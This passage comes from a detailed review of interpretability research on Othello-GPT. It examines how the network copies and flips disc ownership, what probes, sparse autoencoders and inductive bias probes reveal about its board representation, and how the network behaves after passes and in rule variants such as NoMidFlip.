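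The division also suits copying the board from earlier moves. A disc that does not flip changes between "mine" and "theirs" with each turn, so a head that copies its owner from one move back has to reverse the label, while a head that copies from two moves back has to keep it. Maar proposes that the heads copy owners in this way and that their outputs combine into something like a weighted vote. In simplified form:

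```
estimate for square s after move t = sum over k of  a_k × (−1)^k × r_s(t − k)
```

Here r_s(t − k) is the owner the network computed k moves earlier, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". The weight a_k is larger for recent moves and for moves that flipped the disc.

In the sample game, the disc on d4 flips at c4, at c3 and again at d3, and it is "theirs" after both c4 and c3. When the network processes d3, the copy from c3 counts towards "mine" and the copy from c4 towards "theirs". The more recent copy has more weight, so the vote gives "mine". That matches the disc's colour before Black played d3, since d4 was white and White is now to move. The MLP still has to detect that d3 flanks d4 and change the label to "theirs".

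Maar traced these two steps in a real game. The attention heads in layer 1 changed D3 from "theirs" to "mine", correcting an earlier mistake. A single neuron in the same layer then marked D3 as flipped and as "theirs". The neuron's weights match a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 that flanks a diagonal ending at C2.

To measure how much copying explains, Maar reduced the residual stream to its ownership and flip directions plus the average vector, and estimated the attention layers' output from these alone. On occupied squares, the probe assigned the same owner to the estimated output as to the real output 82% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. With only the flip directions, they matched 77% of the time. Maar concludes that the copying circuit roughly approximates what the heads do.

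A similar test of the flipping neurons failed. Maar sorted neurons by the flipping rule they seemed to follow, such as "the line runs up and to the left and ends at C2". At each move, Maar kept the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the output of every other neuron with its average. Keeping those neurons reproduced the network's flips no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where the rules covered many neurons and left few to replace. The neuron for D3 passed the same test. Some neurons therefore flip discs as their weights suggest, but this sorting does not account for the flips as a whole. Maar says the code may contain an error.

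### Marking the discs that have just flipped

A linear probe can find flipped discs in every layer. If the figures of Nanda and colleagues are shifted by one layer, as their ownership figures appear to be, the F1 scores in percent are:

| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

Describing the board by colour or by owner doesn't change which discs have flipped. But a disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who just moved, so it is always "theirs" to the player to move. A probe trained to find flipped discs can therefore pick up part of the ownership direction.

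This makes an edit by Nanda and colleagues harder to interpret. They picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the stream. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a reduction of 71%, compared with 96% when they edited ownership directly. Subtracting the direction therefore affects the predicted next move, but it may do so only by making the disc less "theirs".

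Maar gives better evidence that the network uses flips separately. Of the directions Maar examined, "flipped" had the largest effect on which owner the heads write at later moves. Maar also made the flip directions perpendicular to the ownership directions and found that different heads in the first four layers handle different regions of the board. So one use of the flip signal is to determine which earlier reading of a disc the network uses at later moves.

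### A neuron that uses the board

Neuron 1393 in layer 5, which led Nanda to the ownership labels, is the best-known example of a component that uses the board representation. It responds when C0 is empty, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine", the diagonal pattern that makes C0 a legal move. Some philosophical accounts count an internal state as a representation only if the system uses it in this way.

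An idealised version of neuron 1393 could compute

```
S = (1 if C0 is empty) − r_D1 + r_E2
output = ReLU(S − 2.5)
```

S reaches 3 only when all three conditions hold, and otherwise it is at most 2. Replacing the owners r with colours b, where +1 is black and −1 is white, gives a neuron that works for only one player. With C0 empty:

| Side to move | D1 | E2 | Is C0 legal along this line? | S from owners | S from colours |
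|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | black | yes | 3 | 3 |
| White | black | white | yes | 3 | −1 |
| White | white | black | no | −1 | 3 |

The neuron was active for both colour arrangements, each on the correct player's turns. A neuron that used colours would have missed the second case and responded wrongly in the third.

Nanda also compared the neuron's input weights with the probe directions and found the same three conditions. The board directions account for 64% of the neuron's input. The neuron was highly active almost only in positions with the diagonal pattern, so the pattern seems to be necessary for high activity, though not sufficient. The neuron strongly raises the score of C0, as expected, but also slightly raises that of D1, although D1 is occupied whenever the pattern is present. Nanda left open why this happens and what accounts for the rest of the input.

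### How many neurons follow such rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, searched for neurons that detect the flanking patterns for a particular move. Across 60,000 positions, they found 610 neurons whose activity matched a group of such patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the threshold was lowered to 0.9 and the patterns a neuron detected could belong to different moves.

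They count 1,036 patterns. This equals the 960 derived earlier plus 76 for moves onto the four centre squares, which are never played. If the percentages refer to all 1,036, the higher one amounts to about 98% of the patterns that can occur.

Removing pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other moves by only 0.03%. In layer 7, removing such neurons raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer lowers the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly, because the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

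In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is D1 theirs?" The questions could cover the owner of each square, the latest move and the discs it had flipped, and each prediction used at most four of them. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the corresponding trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons, or fixing them at their average activity, made its predictions much worse.

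A finer test checked whether the neurons serve the particular patterns that their trees describe. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make it legal, for instance one on a diagonal and one along a row. They set the neurons for the first pattern to zero and measured the square's probability in positions with only the first pattern and in positions with only the second:

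| Effect on the square's probability | Squares tested | Pattern of the removed neurons | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | all 60 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Average fall | 48, without those around the centre | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below a tenth of its former value | all 60 | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Falls below a tenth of its former value | 48, without those around the centre | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |

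The neurons matter more for their own pattern, but in most cases the move keeps over a tenth of its former probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that their account is missing other prediction mechanisms. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backup circuits. Nanda found signs of such redundancy in the last layer.

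### Looking for a second copy of the board

If the network has backup circuits, it might also have a backup representation of the board. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained a linear ownership probe on the residual stream after layer 5, and it reached 99.4% accuracy. For each square, they then removed the two directions that distinguish the probe's three labels and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which they describe as chance. They conclude that the network's representation of the board is unique.

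This result is striking because the second probe could have recovered if the network had a spare linear copy. However, 33% is chance only if the scoring gives all three labels equal weight, since always answering "empty" is right for about 47% of squares. If the labels aren't weighted equally, the second probe did worse than a constant answer, which would suggest a problem with its training.

Like the earlier linear probes, this test cannot detect a nonlinear copy. Such a copy would be awkward for the network to use, because every neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. No one has found a component that depends on a nonlinear copy.

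### Whether local rules count against a board

Lin and colleagues drew a more sceptical conclusion from the neurons they studied. Their best guess is that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of independent heuristics" rather than a compact algorithm. For example, one neuron in layer 1 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied.

This rule is often right, but it does not take into account who owned the discs. It also fires when B4 or C4 still belongs to the side to move, and later layers then have to correct the board. The rule does not apply to other parts of the board, so the network needs separate rules there. Lin and colleagues often saw the network's estimate for a square rise and fall between layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up the outputs of many fallible rules.

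A reader commenting on their post objects that a compact algorithm would look much the same inside a transformer. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over squares and directions, making one local check at a time. If all the checks ran at once, the loops would disappear, leaving only many small, apparently unrelated tests. The rules of Othello support this objection, because a move is legal if at least one of its flanking patterns is present. A perfect network could devote a separate neuron to each of the 960 patterns.

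Two networks with equally many local rules could differ in whether those rules work through a board. In the first, each rule would go directly from past moves to the score of a next move. In the second, one group of rules would write the owner of each square into the residual stream, and another group would use those owners to score moves. Only the second network has a board that many rules share, so changing one disc on that board should affect the score of every move that depends on it.

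Othello-GPT mostly resembles the second network. The A4 neuron writes along the same kind of direction that neuron 1393 responds to, and ownership edits change the legal moves in ways that depend on the surrounding discs. The network builds and uses its board through the heuristics. This makes the board an estimate, particularly in early layers, where a rule may have fired wrongly and the error has not yet been corrected.

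Some of the network's rules bypass its board representation. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early on. In endgames, the network often computes the legal moves correctly before it computes the whole board correctly. These shortcuts limit how much of the network's behaviour the board representation explains.

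### What sparse autoencoders find

The tests so far start from labels that researchers chose. Sparse autoencoders learn directions, called features, without such labels, and the first results seemed to be evidence against a board representation. A 2024 report that Singh and colleagues cite found only 9 of 180 board features this way, all for whether a square was empty. The network it studied also predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, far more often than the original network. Later changes to the method raised the number of board features found to 33.

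Karvonen and colleagues scored their autoencoders for the original Othello-GPT on coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each square and disc. Reconstruction measures how accurately the board can be recovered by combining all features that reliably indicate the contents of some square.

| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
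| Best autoencoder on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features encode most of the board, although few of them stand for a single square. This is probably because autoencoder training favours descriptions with few active features, and one feature for a common group of discs can replace a separate feature for each disc. The low early counts are therefore better evidence about the dictionary than about whether the network represents the board.

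Later work looked at how features change with depth. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compared autoencoders with probes and reports fixed properties such as board edges in early layers and changes to discs in deeper ones. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse replacements for the MLPs of a network that plays on a six-by-six board. Simple rules matched 58.1% of the features in layer 0 almost perfectly, but only 1.8% in layer 5.

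Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 of the full-sized network. The studies used different networks and different standards for how close a match had to be. Zhang also attributes many of the unexplained features to gaps in the list of game properties that the rules could use, so a feature without a simple rule may still depend on the board.

### Why training would keep the whole board

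The copying heads explain why the network tracks discs that don't affect the current legal moves. For example, Black's first moves c4 and d3 produce different boards but leave White with the same legal moves. If White then replies c3, Black's legal moves depend on which first move was played. When the network processes c3, the copying heads can copy the earlier disc owners from the vector of Black's first move. If that vector lacks them, the network's next prediction is more likely to be wrong.

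Training passes such errors back along the same route, the one that Rofin and colleagues call pre-caching. If L(t) is the prediction error after move t and h(t, l) is the stream at that move after layer l, the signal that shapes h(t, l) is

```
d(total error)/dh(t, l) = sum over t′ ≥ t of  dL(t′)/dh(t, l)
```

The sum includes every later move whose remaining layers can still use h(t, l). No later move can use the last layer's output, so only the error at move t is left there. Training can therefore favour keeping information about currently irrelevant discs in early and middle layers, but not in the last layer's output. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that probes recover these discs less accurately than relevant ones, and that the gap grows with depth.

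Their other route, circuit sharing, is consistent with the local rules because the A4 neuron fires whenever someone plays A4, whether or not the discs on B4 to D4 affect the next move.

Maar found that even the last MLP depends mostly on what attention supplies. Maar gave this MLP only the output of layer 0 and the output of the last attention heads, leaving out what the layers in between had added directly to the residual stream. The share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to just 0.061%. This doesn't show that the information came from earlier moves, because the heads can also attend to the current one.

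### Which labels the components respond to

The components that use the board respond to ownership, as neuron 1393 does. Singh and colleagues did not fit trees with black and white labels, but their trees are still informative because the inputs included neither the disc colours nor the side to move. Counting discs would in principle reveal whose turn it is, but a tree cannot count them with only four questions. Ownership therefore leaves less than 30% of the variation in activity for colour to explain in the 913 well-explained neurons in layer 5.

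These neurons combine the owners of several squares and raise the scores of particular moves. The network therefore derives legal moves from its representation of who owns each square relative to the player to move, though computing the board and computing legal moves overlap somewhat.

It is still unclear how the network decides whose discs are "mine". The early heads select moves by whether they were made an even or odd number of steps back, in nearly the same way in every game. This rule relies on the players alternating turns, so it separates their moves correctly only until someone passes. After a pass, a head that had been following one player would select the other player's moves from before the pass, and the network would assign those discs to the wrong side unless another circuit corrected the error.

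## Comparing positions on which the candidates disagree

In most positions, disc colours, ownership relative to the player to move, and legal moves change together, so a network that tracks one of them can appear to track another. They can be told apart after passes, in endgames, when different move orders reach the same board, and when the same move list produces different boards under different rules.

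### After a pass

Many of Othello-GPT's attention heads select earlier moves by turn parity, but a pass makes parity give the wrong player, and the move list does not mark passes. Suppose that only a1 and h1 are empty, row 1 reads as follows, and every disc in rows 2 to 8 is white:

```
   a b c d e f g h
1  . B W W W W B .
```

If nobody has passed in the first 58 moves, it is Black's turn. Black cannot move, because every line from a1 or h1 either starts with a black disc or contains only white ones. Black passes, and White can play either square. If White chooses a1, Black still cannot play h1 and passes again:

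| Moves played | Next player by parity | Player who actually moves | Legal moves for the player given by parity | Actual legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Black | White | none | a1, h1 |
| 59 | White | White | h1 | h1 |

If "mine" follows the side to move, the white discs are "mine" after 58 moves, and the network can identify a1 and h1 as legal. If "mine" follows parity, the white discs are "theirs", and no move is legal. Parity also yields no legal moves right after the first pass in any game, because it gives the turn to the player who has just passed for lack of a move. That player may have legal moves later, but it will be the other player's turn. A network that stored colours would fail too if it took the turn from parity, since colours alone do not determine which moves are legal.

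To handle a pass, the network has to detect that the player due to move has no legal move, then predict the other player's moves. For this it needs to represent the board or both players' legal moves, not just one player's.

Garg found that Othello-GPT's top move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% after a pass. The error rate after a pass was 1.33%, about 23 times the overall rate. Garg does not specify whether "after a pass" covers only the next prediction or all later ones in the game. In either case, the group is small. Even if all 34 of the network's errors came after passes, an error rate of 1.33% would mean that the group contained only about 2,560 of the 58,992 positions.

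A network that relied on parity alone could reach 98.67% only by luck. In the example above, guessing either empty square would work, because both are legal. Passes happen mainly in endgames, when few squares are empty, so the figure should be compared with how often a randomly chosen empty square is legal in the same positions. Chance could explain it only if nearly every empty square in those positions were legal, which is unlikely. The higher error rate should also be compared with the rate in equally late positions from games without a pass, since late positions may be harder anyway.

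The network may find some late moves without using its board representation, so accurate moves after a pass do not show that it has corrected that representation. Probe accuracy would be better evidence, because after an odd number of passes a probe that does well with parity labels must do badly with labels based on the side to move. Nanda and colleagues use parity labels and Garg uses labels based on the side to move, but neither study reports probe accuracy separately for positions after passes.

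Garg's overall figure still sets a limit. The linear probe was wrong on 1.4% of squares. If the stored owners followed parity, the probe would misread nearly every disc after an odd number of passes. Let q be the share of such positions, and suppose that discs fill about 90% of the board by then:

```
0.9 × q ≤ 0.014, so q ≤ 0.016
```

Anyone can measure q, the share of positions that follow an odd number of passes, by generating random games. If q is clearly above 1.6%, the code cannot simply follow parity.

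Baldwin allowed for passes when he labelled discs "mine" and "theirs", and his linear probes were over 97% accurate in the last four layers. However, his network is a weaker test because it is unclear whether it had to infer passes. Its vocabulary has a token for passing, yet he also writes that counting moves does not always give the next player. Both can be true only if the token takes up no place in the list, since otherwise a player's turns would always fall on odd places or always on even ones. When he edited the turn, the middle layers reassigned the discs, which suggests that a network could correct itself the same way after a pass.

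### Legal moves that come right before the board

If Othello-GPT always derived legal moves from its board representation, the relevant part of the board would have to be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. A network that represented only legal moves would not need a correct board at any layer. A network that distinguished positions only when different sequences of legal moves could follow from them would need to represent only the discs that can still affect a later move.

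Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which their linear probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the output layer to the residual stream after each layer and looked for the first layer at which the N highest-scoring moves were the N legal ones. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board readings, and this became more common towards the end of the game. In some positions, the probes did not read the whole board correctly at any layer.

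This comparison is a stricter test of the board than of the moves. If a probe read each square correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would read all 64 correctly only 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴). The moves also become easier to find late in the game, because an empty square is more likely to be legal. When every empty square is legal, the network needs only the locations of the empty squares, and it has this information before the end of the first layer.

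Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser criteria. One required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the other only the "minimum set" of squares that make each legal move playable. The moves still came first in many endgames.

In the position with a1 and h1 empty, 30 of the 62 discs share no row, column or diagonal with either square, so their colours cannot affect any later move. A network that no longer represented these 30 colours would fail the full-board test, and probably the 90% test too, but it would pass the minimum-set test, because every disc in that set lies on a line with an empty square. Losing information about irrelevant discs can therefore explain a less accurate board, but not why the network predicts legal moves correctly before it represents the minimum set correctly.

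Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits might predict legal moves by combining "this square is empty" with features such as "surrounded by my discs" or "on the border". These circuits could run alongside the one that uses the board. Alternatively, the early layers could make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board. The predictions obtained by applying the output layer after each layer fit gradual refinement. Over whole games, the top move was illegal in 21.5% of cases after the first layer, 11.2% after the third, 4.9% after the fifth and 0.1% after the eighth, compared with 85.6% for an untrained network.

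Whatever shortcuts the network uses late in the game, it still relies on its board representation. After move 30, the board edits described earlier still removed 94% of the errors, close to the 96% on the main benchmark. A network that predicted late moves only from empty squares and borders would not respond this way to a change in a disc's owner.

Nanda and colleagues leave open why the board representation becomes less accurate in endgames. Discs that share no line with an empty square could help explain this, because they can never flip again. If long chains of flips cause the errors, these discs should be among the easiest to track, since the attention heads can copy their owners from many earlier moves. If the network instead drops information it does not need, most of the errors should be on these discs.

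### Different move orders that reach one board

The sample game opens c4, c3, d3. The order d3, c3, c4 leads to exactly the same board:

```
   a b c d e f
2  . . . . . .
3  . . W B * .
4  . . B B B .
5  . . * B W .
6  . . . . . .
```

White can play c5 or e3 in both games, and the possible continuations are also the same. A network should treat the two move lists alike if it represents either kind of board or the future-equivalence class, but it might not if its predictions depend on rules tied to particular move orders.

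Vafa and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test of what they call sequence compression. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. For two move lists that reach the same board, they sample 30 complete continuations that the network accepts after the first list and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The board scores 0 if any move is rejected and 1 otherwise. The compression score is the average over many boards.

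Their second test, sequence distinction, uses two lists that lead to different boards. It looks at distinguishing continuations, the shortest ones that are possible after the first list but not after the second. For the lists d3 and c4, "c3, b3" is one of them. The test gives two scores:

```
recall    = share of the true distinguishing continuations
            that the network also accepts after list 1 only
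precision = share of the network's distinguishing continuations
            that are really legal after list 1 only
```

They applied both tests to the two networks of Li and colleagues:

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

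The network trained on random games almost always gives the same continuations for the same board. Vafa and colleagues tested it on boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. These boards come mostly from openings, because Othello has about 55,000 possible sequences of seven moves and random games rarely reach the same board after that. But each sampled continuation runs to the end of the game, so the network has to stay consistent for some 50 more moves.

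The distinction scores are weaker evidence against a code for legal moves alone. Vafa and colleagues compared boards after equally many moves in random games. Such boards usually differ in their empty squares and often in their legal moves, so a network can tell most of them apart at the next move. Pairs like the positions after the openings d3 and c4 are more informative, because they have the same legal moves but different legal continuations later. The published scores do not report such pairs separately, though later fine-tuning tests examine them specifically. Neither the scores nor the fine-tuning tests can distinguish a code for colours from a code for owners, because no test of which positions a network treats alike can do so.

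The championship network's compression score of zero may make it look worse than it is. Thirty continuations of a little over 50 moves contain about 1,600 moves, so if one move in 300 fell below the threshold after the second list, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of boards would pass. The threshold also suits random games better than championship games. With only 60 playable squares, the ideal prediction for random games gives every legal move at least 1.7%, while the network trained on them gives illegal moves far less than 1%. A network trained on championship games can give a bad but legal move less than 1%, which the test treats as rejecting the move. Balogh and Jelasity criticise the method for needing such an "ad hoc" threshold.

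Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues needs no threshold for what counts as accepted. They let each network choose its most probable moves but sometimes replaced a choice with a random legal move, which they call a detour. These are the shares of games that stayed legal throughout:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
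| Random games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At a 1% chance per move, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour. The figure of 0.66 therefore means that the championship network made an illegal move in about three quarters of the games that did contain one. The threshold cannot explain this failure. The network performs well on familiar lines of play, but its predictions do not reliably follow the rules in positions that strong players rarely reach. A test of outputs cannot show whether its board representation is poor or whether it uses a reasonable one badly.

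Networks trained on random games do not always do better in such comparisons. Balogh and Jelasity had chess networks play against an opponent that made random legal moves, and counted the games in which the network's top choice was illegal at some point. This happened in 67% of games for a network trained on 10 million random games, 15% for one trained on 8 million games between chess engines, and 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. Game length could explain part of the difference, because a network that plays well may beat a random opponent quickly and so have fewer chances to make an illegal move.

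### One move list, two boards

Changing the rules reverses the previous test. In *MetaOthello*, a variant called NoMidFlip has the same starting position and the same condition for legal moves as ordinary Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line. If Black plays a1, row 1 can therefore turn out differently:

```
before the move          . W W W W W B .
after, in Othello        B B B B B B B .
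after, in NoMidFlip      B B W W W B B .
```

The researchers trained one network on 20 million games of each kind, without naming the game in the move list. Many lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For these, the best prediction for a move x mixes the two sets of legal moves:

```
P(x) = P(Othello)   × [x legal in Othello]   / (number of legal moves in Othello)
     + P(NoMidFlip) × [x legal in NoMidFlip] / (number of legal moves in NoMidFlip)
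```

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Suppose the games are equally likely, Othello allows four moves, NoMidFlip allows five, and three are legal in both. Each shared move should then get a probability of 22.5%, the move legal only in Othello 12.5%, and each move legal only in NoMidFlip 10%.

A network that represented only legal moves would need just this blended list, while one that worked from boards would need both versions of squares such as c1, d1 and e1. Linear probes trained on NoMidFlip positions could recover the contents of squares where the games differed, so the network kept information about both boards. The probes were most accurate at layer 5 and became less accurate as the game went on.

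It did so with largely shared directions. In early and late layers, the directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. They differed most for squares on which the games often disagree. At layer 8, the probability of disagreement accounted for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed. The directions for "empty" were nearly identical, which makes sense because an occupied square stays occupied in both games. Editing the board representation with the other game's probe changed the predicted moves almost as accurately as using the matching probe.

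The network also has a separate circuit that controls which game's moves it favours. The MLP in layer 4 writes a strong signal for squares on which the two boards disagree and almost none for the others. An attention head and the MLP in layer 5 then pass this signal on. The researchers steered the circuit on move lists that fitted both games and measured the probability given to moves that were legal in only one. Othello's share of this probability was 48% without steering, and rose to 68% or fell to 1% depending on the direction of steering.

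A related experiment pushed the residual stream at layer 5 towards NoMidFlip. The network then favoured NoMidFlip's legal moves, but the NoMidFlip board that the probes read in later layers hardly changed, even on the disputed squares. This is hard to explain if the board readings were only a code for the predicted moves. In earlier experiments, by contrast, changing the board also changed the predicted moves. The new experiment only partly separates the board from legal moves, because both games use the same rule for legality. It changes which board's moves the network favours without changing which moves a given board allows.

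A second pair of games, ordinary Othello and a version called Iago, differs only in which token stands for which square. In a network trained on both, the raw similarity between the two games' probe directions was 0.03, no higher than for shuffled directions. A rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. This shows that the board representation is not tied to particular tokens. This result cannot favour one candidate over another, because boards, legal moves and future-equivalence classes all correspond exactly between the two games. None of the variants tests whether the networks represent colour or ownership either, since *MetaOthello* uses only the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Its vocabulary also includes a token for skipped turns, so these networks do not test the case where passes are unmarked.

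With DelFlank, the variant in which flanked discs disappear, the network stops keeping a second board once that board no longer helps predict the next move. Random DelFlank games soon include a move that is illegal in Othello. Of 20 million such games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Othello at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. A longer move list that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from Othello, and the best prediction of the next move doesn't depend on the DelFlank board. On these lists, the probe for the Othello board was about 99% accurate at layer 5, and the probe for the DelFlank board was about 67% accurate.

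The moves determine the DelFlank board as fully as the Othello board, but only the Othello board helps to predict the next move. Even the 67% may overstate how much of the DelFlank board remains, because the two boards agree on many squares. Steering the network towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the figure to 77%, so the network can rebuild part of that board if it is steered early enough. These results suggest that training leads the network to track a board when doing so helps prediction, not merely when the moves determine it.

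## Retraining the network on new tasks to see which positions it treats alike

The tests described so far examine networks on the task they were trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues retrain networks on new tasks and check which positions the networks then treat alike. The retrained networks tend to give matching answers for different boards that have the same legal moves. This is the strongest case for the view that the board representation is about legal moves.

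### How the inductive bias probe works

Many rules fit any small set of examples. Which of them a network generalises from depends on tendencies it already has, known as its inductive bias. If a network organises positions by board, an answer it learns for one move list should carry over to any other list that leads to the same board. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests this in five steps:

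1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. Move lists that lead to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled move lists, which means continuing its training on this new task.
3. Record the labels that the copy predicts for a fixed set of other move lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. For each pair of move lists, count how often the copies give both the same label.

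Since the labels are random, the predictions for unseen boards are neither right nor wrong, and only the pattern of agreement matters. The score for respecting state (R-IB) measures agreement between lists that lead to the same board. The score for distinguishing state (D-IB) measures disagreement between lists that lead to different boards. On the published scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. Vafa and colleagues do not give the rescaling formula, but the following one fits that description:

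```
R-IB = 2 × (share of same-board pairs with equal predictions) − 1
D-IB = 2 × (share of different-board pairs with unequal predictions)
```

The factor of 2 in the second line is needed because random labels agree half the time even on unrelated boards. (One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses the scale, but it goes on to treat large values as better, as the rest of the paper does.)

Four positions from earlier examples show how the scores work. The lists "c4, c3, d3" and "d3, c3, c4" lead to the same board. The lists "c4" and "d3" lead to different boards with the same legal moves. Suppose that three learners, each using different information, make these predictions in four runs:

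| Move list | White's legal moves | Learner using the board | Learner using legal moves | Learner using the move list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c4, c3, d3 | c5, e3 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| d3, c3, c4 | c5, e3 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| c4 | c3, c5, e3 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| d3 | c3, c5, e3 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 |
| **R-IB** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **D-IB** | | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

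The learner that uses legal moves always gives c4 and d3 the same label. This is one of five pairs with different boards, and the labels in the other four pairs match half the time, so its D-IB is 0.8. The learner that uses the move list treats two routes to the same board as unrelated, so its R-IB is 0. The probe needs both scores because a learner that always answered 0 would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.

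### Results for five kinds of network

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Their transformer has 12 layers, four more than Othello-GPT. The others (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2) process a list one item at a time and update an internal memory. After this pretraining, each network's top move was legal in at least 99.2% of cases. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned networks of the same design that started from random weights:

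| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

By the formula above, the pretrained transformer gave equal predictions for 85% of pairs with the same board and 69% of pairs with different boards. For the untrained transformer, the figures were 85% and 58%. Pretraining on Othello made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

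But the untrained transformer hasn't learned how discs flip, so its high scores also show that a network can do fairly well on this test without representing a board. The choice of test positions may explain how. In random games, two lists that reach the same board are almost always reorderings of the same moves, so a network that encoded only which squares appear in a list would seem to recognise when two lists reach the same board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues took all their test positions from 210 orderings of a single ten-move opening. The complete openings all contain the same ten squares, but the test also uses their shorter beginnings, 2,100 lists in all, and many of these contain different squares. A network that encoded only which squares are occupied could still separate many of the boards, and would treat all orderings of the same moves alike. An untrained transformer may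 come close to this, since its attention heads add up information from earlier moves.

Pretraining lowered D-IB in all five designs and raised R-IB in all but the transformer. Pretrained networks were thus generally more likely to apply a label to the same board reached by other routes, but also to different boards. With 10 fine-tuning examples, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.578 and 0.853. The same pretrained network can therefore appear poor or good at distinguishing boards, depending on how many examples it is fine-tuned on.

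### Boards with equal and with different legal moves

To find out what the networks use instead of the board, Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different boards by whether the two boards had the same legal moves. A network that grouped positions by legal moves alone would have a D-IB of 0 for pairs with the same legal moves and 1 for the other pairs.

| Pretrained network | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
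|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network is worse at distinguishing boards that have the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues report that all five gaps are statistically significant. They take this as evidence that the networks group positions by legal moves.

The numbers do not support a code for legal moves alone. The transformer gives equal predictions for 77% of pairs with different boards but the same legal moves, compared with 85% of pairs with the same board. If it used only legal moves, these two shares would be equal. (The extra agreement for equal boards could still come from their having the same moves in a different order.)

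Grouping by legal moves also explains very little of the low overall scores. The transformer's D-IB is 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.624 for all pairs. The two figures can be this close only if few pairs have the same legal moves, and the RNN's scores imply that fewer than 1% do. Nearly all the pairs that the networks fail to distinguish therefore have different legal moves, so something else must cause the networks to treat them alike.

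### Rebuilding boards and counting discs

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board. Mamba models often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. The researchers conclude that the network recovers "enough of" the board to calculate legal next moves.

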